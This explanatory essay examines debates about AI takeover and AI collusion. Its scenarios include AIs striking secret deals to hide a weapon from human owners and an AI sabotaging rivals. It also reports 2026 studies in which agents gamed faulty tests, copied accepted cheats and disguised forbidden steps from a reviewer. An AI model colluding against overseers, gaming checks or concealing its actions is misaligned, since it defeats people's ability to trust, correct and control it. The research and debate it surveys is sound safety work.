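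Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, applies the same objection to the book's title. He has some sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he says Yudkowsky and Soares often drop those conditions, and then they also have to show that nothing important will change before anyone builds one. He expects that by then the world will have had powerful AIs for a while and researchers will be more used to seeing them do unintended harm. Mowshowitz answers that the changes that would save us probably won't come soon or by default.

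The philosopher Will MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, each year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He puts the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10 to 20 percent. He hopes that people can use each generation of AI to help align and control the next. He calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, such as 1 to 40 percent, and his own estimates are toward the lower end. He concludes that people should try many measures at once, including ways to slow AI down.

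In a published reply, Bensinger compares a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He expects people and weak AIs to make almost no progress on alignment while companies race, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is probably also too weak to do that work. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all these measures together would fall short. A commenter asked in response why anyone should be confident that they would be enough without a global halt. The commenter's question is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the measures would fail.

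Piper says Yudkowsky and Soares rely on two premises that they hardly defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. They do have an argument against waiting that doesn't depend on an overnight leap. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the ladder ends. Climbing slowly helps only if the climbers can tell that they are near the top.

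### How much is a lead worth?

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that several AIs of similar strength are more likely than a single dominant one, though he holds this view with little confidence. He thinks a leader can pull away only if it doubles its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that every AI follows the same path of steady doubling, and that the leader is three months ahead. Its advantage is then 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time:

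| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| six months | 1.4-fold |
| month | 8-fold |
| half month | 64-fold |

The same three months could therefore mean a slight edge or a huge one. Millidge gives several reasons to expect slow doubling. Training a new model takes three to six months, so in a close race the leader might complete only one round of improvement before its rivals arrive. More chips and electricity also take months or years to obtain, and each further gain in performance has so far needed a much larger increase in resources. But he allows that the cycle could be much shorter if an AI learned new skills as it worked, or improved the software around it, without training a successor.

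The leader would also have to turn its advantage into power before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way, since an AI that got into its rivals' computers could delete their models or plant subtle faults in them. Sable does something like this when it corrupts other companies' training runs. Winning elections, or making enough money to buy up the world's computing power, would probably take longer than a few months' lead allows.

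A small lead could still compound, because a stronger AI can gather resources faster. Millidge expects the weaker AIs to prevent this by joining forces, as players of strategy games do when one gets too strong. If capability added up, two rivals could match a leader with a 1.4-fold advantage, but it would take eight to match an 8-fold advantage and 64 to match a 64-fold one. But capability may not add up, since any number of weak chess players can consult each other and still lose to Stockfish.

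The gaps between publicly available models were short in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second, just behind Anthropic's. But the leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so outsiders cannot tell how far the best AI is ahead of the second-best.

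These figures fit Yudkowsky's claim that restraint by one company gains little time. They are also evidence that a hostile AI would face rivals nearly as strong as itself if progress continued at its present pace. If MacAskill's best guess about automated research is right, a three-month lead would equal 9 to 15 months of progress at today's rate. That would be a serious advantage, but much smaller than the two-century gap between the cavalry regiment and the modern army in chapter 6.

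### Sable's world and the world of late 2026

Kraus objects that in the Sable story, AI advances but the rest of the world doesn't change. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically. Governments have no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. Kraus thinks job losses, scams and other visible disruptions could well alarm people before a superintelligence arrives. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. Kraus says that assessing such a broad claim would take another book.

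The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 makes it possible to compare the two worlds at a similar point. Several strong AI developers are now close behind one another, and AI misbehavior is public knowledge. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026) reported that António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) described AI as a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections.

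Kraus was therefore right about the setting. If a wave of unexplained cyberattacks or a strange new disease appeared now, many people would suspect AI. But suspicion may not lead to a quick response. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Public alarm also hasn't stopped the leading companies from building more capable models.

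The proof doesn't test whether a superintelligence would win, because it required none of the skills that Sable uses to escape and hide. The lack of a takeover so far is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he has said he expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. That makes his view hard to check in advance. Christiano's slow takeoff would be easier to recognize, because world output would have to double within four years while people still had time to react.

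## Would other AIs protect humans?

If the first superintelligence had rivals of similar strength, they might hold it back. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a breakthrough would let a single AI take control of the world before others could compete, but they consider this "a hard call". They therefore also argue that if there were many strong AIs, those AIs would reach agreements with each other and leave humans out.

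Yudkowsky and Soares use "a single AI" to mean any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself. A million copies working toward the same end would count as a single AI.

### How rival AIs could make a deal

Yudkowsky made this argument in items 34 and 35 of the 2022 essay. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different aims sharing a world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with humans. Parties to a deal need a reason to trust that the others will keep it. People rely on reputation and courts, but superintelligences might be able to predict each other's behavior by studying each other's code, which humans could not do reliably. Yudkowsky concludes that sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably act as one, even if people had set them against each other.

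In his example, one AI designs molecular machines and another checks the design for hidden dangers. Their owners don't know that the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer hides a weapon in its plans. It may not know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any AI that checks the design and lets it through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to stay silent. The designer could also hide in its plans the code for a new superintelligence built to divide the universe between the two AIs. Only the checker would recognize what the code does.

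The checker's choice depends heavily on the size of the rewards. Suppose the owners could somehow promise it 1 percent of the universe for reporting a dangerous design, and the designer offers it half. Half is worth fifty times as much to an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible, so it should take the designer's offer if it sees more than a 2 percent chance that the takeover will succeed and the designer will keep its word. An AI that preferred a safe reward to a gamble would need better odds.

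In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other ways for AIs to build trust. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a successor to represent them both. People could not help build the successor, because they could neither propose a trustworthy design nor recognize one that would cheat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that AIs would need property rights among themselves and that these would protect human property too. They say AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation as a thief. They also imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They can't say when or how this arrangement would break down, but they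 predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power.

The mouse city is a fair comparison if the gap between AIs and people is as wide as the gap between people and mice. It fits less well if the AIs are only somewhat better than humans, because people would still control the AIs' chips and electricity and could understand at least part of what the AIs were doing.

### What if some of the AIs were aligned?

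Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they could build many and hope that the good ones would make a deal on humanity's behalf. Humans might then get a tenth of the universe.

That would be an enormous success, since survival requires only one planet. If even a few of the strong AIs cared about people, their skill at bargaining with other AIs would help to protect us. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope because they think nobody can yet align any strong AI, and that humanity is nowhere near managing it 10 percent of the time. On their view, a thousand AIs with a thousand strange aims would be no better for humans than one. Since this argument depends on their view of alignment, someone more optimistic about alignment has little reason to accept it.

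Kraus is more optimistic. He points out that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence emerges. He thinks alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that it may not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream instead of a desire to spread their genes. Kraus answers that no engineer could pause evolution, check the results and change course.

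A simple calculation supports his point about imperfect alignment. If ten AIs check every dangerous design, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being honest, the chance that at least one will report a hidden weapon is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance of being honest, it rises to 99.9 percent. But people would have to believe the honest checker and still be able to act on its report. The checkers would also have to be independent. Ten copies of one model might all be honest or all dishonest, in which case the chance of a report in the first example would stay at 10 percent.

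The blogger Peter McCluskey took a middle position in 2022. He was replying to Yudkowsky's items 34 and 35 and to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that proposes keeping AIs in check much as the US Constitution does with politicians. McCluskey says the Constitution works only because politicians have limited ability to collude, and he expects AIs to cooperate with each other more than with humans. He compares humans' position to that of cats, which have done well at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet but have no say when people cooperate to spay them.

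McCluskey doubts that AIs could combine their aims as neatly as Yudkowsky supposes. An AI's aims may not fit into a formula, and the AI may be unable to prove that the code it shows others is the code it runs. Evolution also selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, whereas developers have less reason to select AIs for understanding other AIs. He therefore thinks AIs at about the human level are unlikely to merge their aims, and that they will take an unpredictable amount of time to learn how. In the meantime, people might have enough bargaining power to get some of their own values into any deal the AIs make, though he is unsure and finds the uncertainty frightening.

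McCluskey sees more promise in proposals by the researcher Eric Drexler for preventing collusion. Developers could use several different AIs to suggest answers and several others to criticize them, so that any one critic could expose a plot. They could also clear the AIs' memories between tasks and tell each AI only what it needs to know. Yudkowsky's designer gets around some of these measures, because it makes its offer to any checker and doesn't need to have met it before. But the checker must still be able to verify the offer, which is harder if it sees only the design and not the designer's code. McCluskey gives these measures a 50 percent chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution. He thinks they are affordable, but that typical developers won't bother with them unless many people are worried about collusion.

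### Could trade make peace pay?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look for a way to live with AIs that are misaligned. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes both sides toward conflict. A company owns its AI and will shut down or retrain one whose aims differ from its own, so the AI has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike before it does. They illustrate this with a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

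| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if neither did. A peace treaty would not help, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it.

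Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the contract. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. War remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well, but both sides now have a strong reason to settle on peace.

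The model values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fixed fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/*d*. This exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if *d* is below 0.06 percent, or about 20 percent a year at one trade a day. So an AI that saw a 25 percent chance each year of humans turning on it would do better to attack at once. The payoffs are invented, but the problem is real when AI is improving fast. Salib and Goldstein also warn that a side losing its advantage has a reason to strike early.

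Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain why a superhuman AI might want to trade with people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for whatever it values most. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. It would then do better to seize the power plants and let humans "starve in the dark".

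Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that humans would have no leverage. Salib and Goldstein's own account of bargaining shows how this could happen. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so they can share the other 20 percent by staying at peace. If instead the AI would win 99 percent of the time and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect 98 percent from fighting, and humans could bargain for no more than about 2 percent. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

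Salib and Goldstein accept this. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Salib conceded the same point in the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, when Filan pointed out that a side sure of winning with few losses has no dilemma. Their proposal is therefore for AIs that are dangerous but still have something to fear from humans. If such an AI owned property, it might even help defend the legal system against a stronger AI, unless the stronger AI could credibly promise to leave that property alone.

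### Evidence from 2026

Nobody has tested bargaining between superintelligences, since none exist. But anyone who wants AIs to defend humans needs them to stay honest when other AIs are dishonest, and researchers can test that now. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

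Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted it. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. When Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

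Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up in time. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. But where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

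About four-fifths of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also copied each other rather than negotiating. Even so, the results give us reason not to count copies of one model as independent guards, because they can fail together without secretly agreeing to. Claude Opus 5.5's record is a reason to mix models from different developers.

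AIs could also help by making other AIs safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of Claude agents work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, power seeking and giving in to users' false beliefs. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, their top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers suggested methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favored the agents, because only they could keep revising their methods.

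In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score on an alignment test to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent. This gives some support to the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues measured only the ten known problems. They also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Mostly, the agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise forbidden steps so the reviewer wouldn't notice them.

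Many important questions in alignment have no test that shows whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if none of the AIs were trying to deceive anyone. People would then trust a misaligned AI because they believed they had aligned it.

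Judging research is one of the tasks that are hard to score, and AIs are still bad at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. The best model agreed with the key 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimate for human researchers was 77 percent. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. A model that can't reliably tell good safety research from bad would be a poor judge of whether another AI's alignment plan will work.

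People are not very reliable judges either. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Before discussing the proposals with each other, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. This lends some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humans cannot tell which solutions to the alignment problem are right, although the researchers were judging short proposals, not finished solutions they could test.
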